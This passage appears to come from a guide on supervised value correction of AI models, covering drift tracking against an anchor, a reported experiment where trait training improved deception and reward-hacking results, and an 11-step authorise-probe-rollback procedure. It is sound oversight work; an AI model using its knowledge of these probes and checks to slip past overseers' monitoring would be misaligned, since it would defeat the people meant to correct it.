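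Many small approved changes can also add up to drift, as they can when the trainer resets the anchor on a schedule. Comparing the current model with the original shows the total change, but the overseers also need a running record of every change they approved to tell how much of that total they authorised. Any change the record doesn't account for is drift. The tolerance for disclosure to employers should apply to the total change since the original model, rather than restart with each correction.

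Evidence also supports the objection that some unplanned changes are improvements. The Decoder (2026) reports in *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer* that OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and concern for human well-being into its usual reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. Training on health data alone also improved results on deception and reward hacking. A rule that rejected every unpredicted change would have rejected those gains.

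But a change can look like an improvement only because the measure is wrong, as happened at Google. It is safer for overseers to treat an unplanned improvement as a proposal, which they can write down as a new target, test on fresh prompts and then decide whether to authorise. This may delay a real gain by a few weeks. In the same OpenAI experiment, later harmful training was less able to remove the traits that had been taught. That helps if the traits are right, but it might make a mistaken one harder to correct, which is a reason for care before making any trait permanent.

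### From a written target to a new anchor or a rollback

1. Name the people who can authorise the change, and have them record why the old value is wrong.
2. Write down the target, the scope and the borderline cases. List the values that must not change, with a tolerance for each.
3. Save the current model, the anchor point and the importance weights.
4. Write the probes and keep them out of training. Run them twice on the unchanged model to measure the noise.
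5. Run hand-written examples of good and bad disclosures through the scoring procedure, and repair it if any bad ones score well.
6. Train the correction with the anchor released as narrowly as the records allow. Train control runs alongside it, and check trait directions and a few probes at regular checkpoints.
7. Test the result in emergencies that were not in the training data and on everything that should have stayed the same, with reasoning on and off. Compare it with the original model as well as the latest anchor point.
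8. If a result is undecided, collect more replies before training any further.
9. If the correction falls short but nothing else has moved, adjust the reward or the anchor and return to step 6.
10. If another value has moved beyond its tolerance, roll back to the saved copy and revise the data or the scope. Training the leak away is riskier, because a behaviour that training has reversed can return quickly.
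11. If every test passes, re-center the anchor on the corrected model and recompute the importance weights. Keep the old copy, and repeat the probes after each later round of training.
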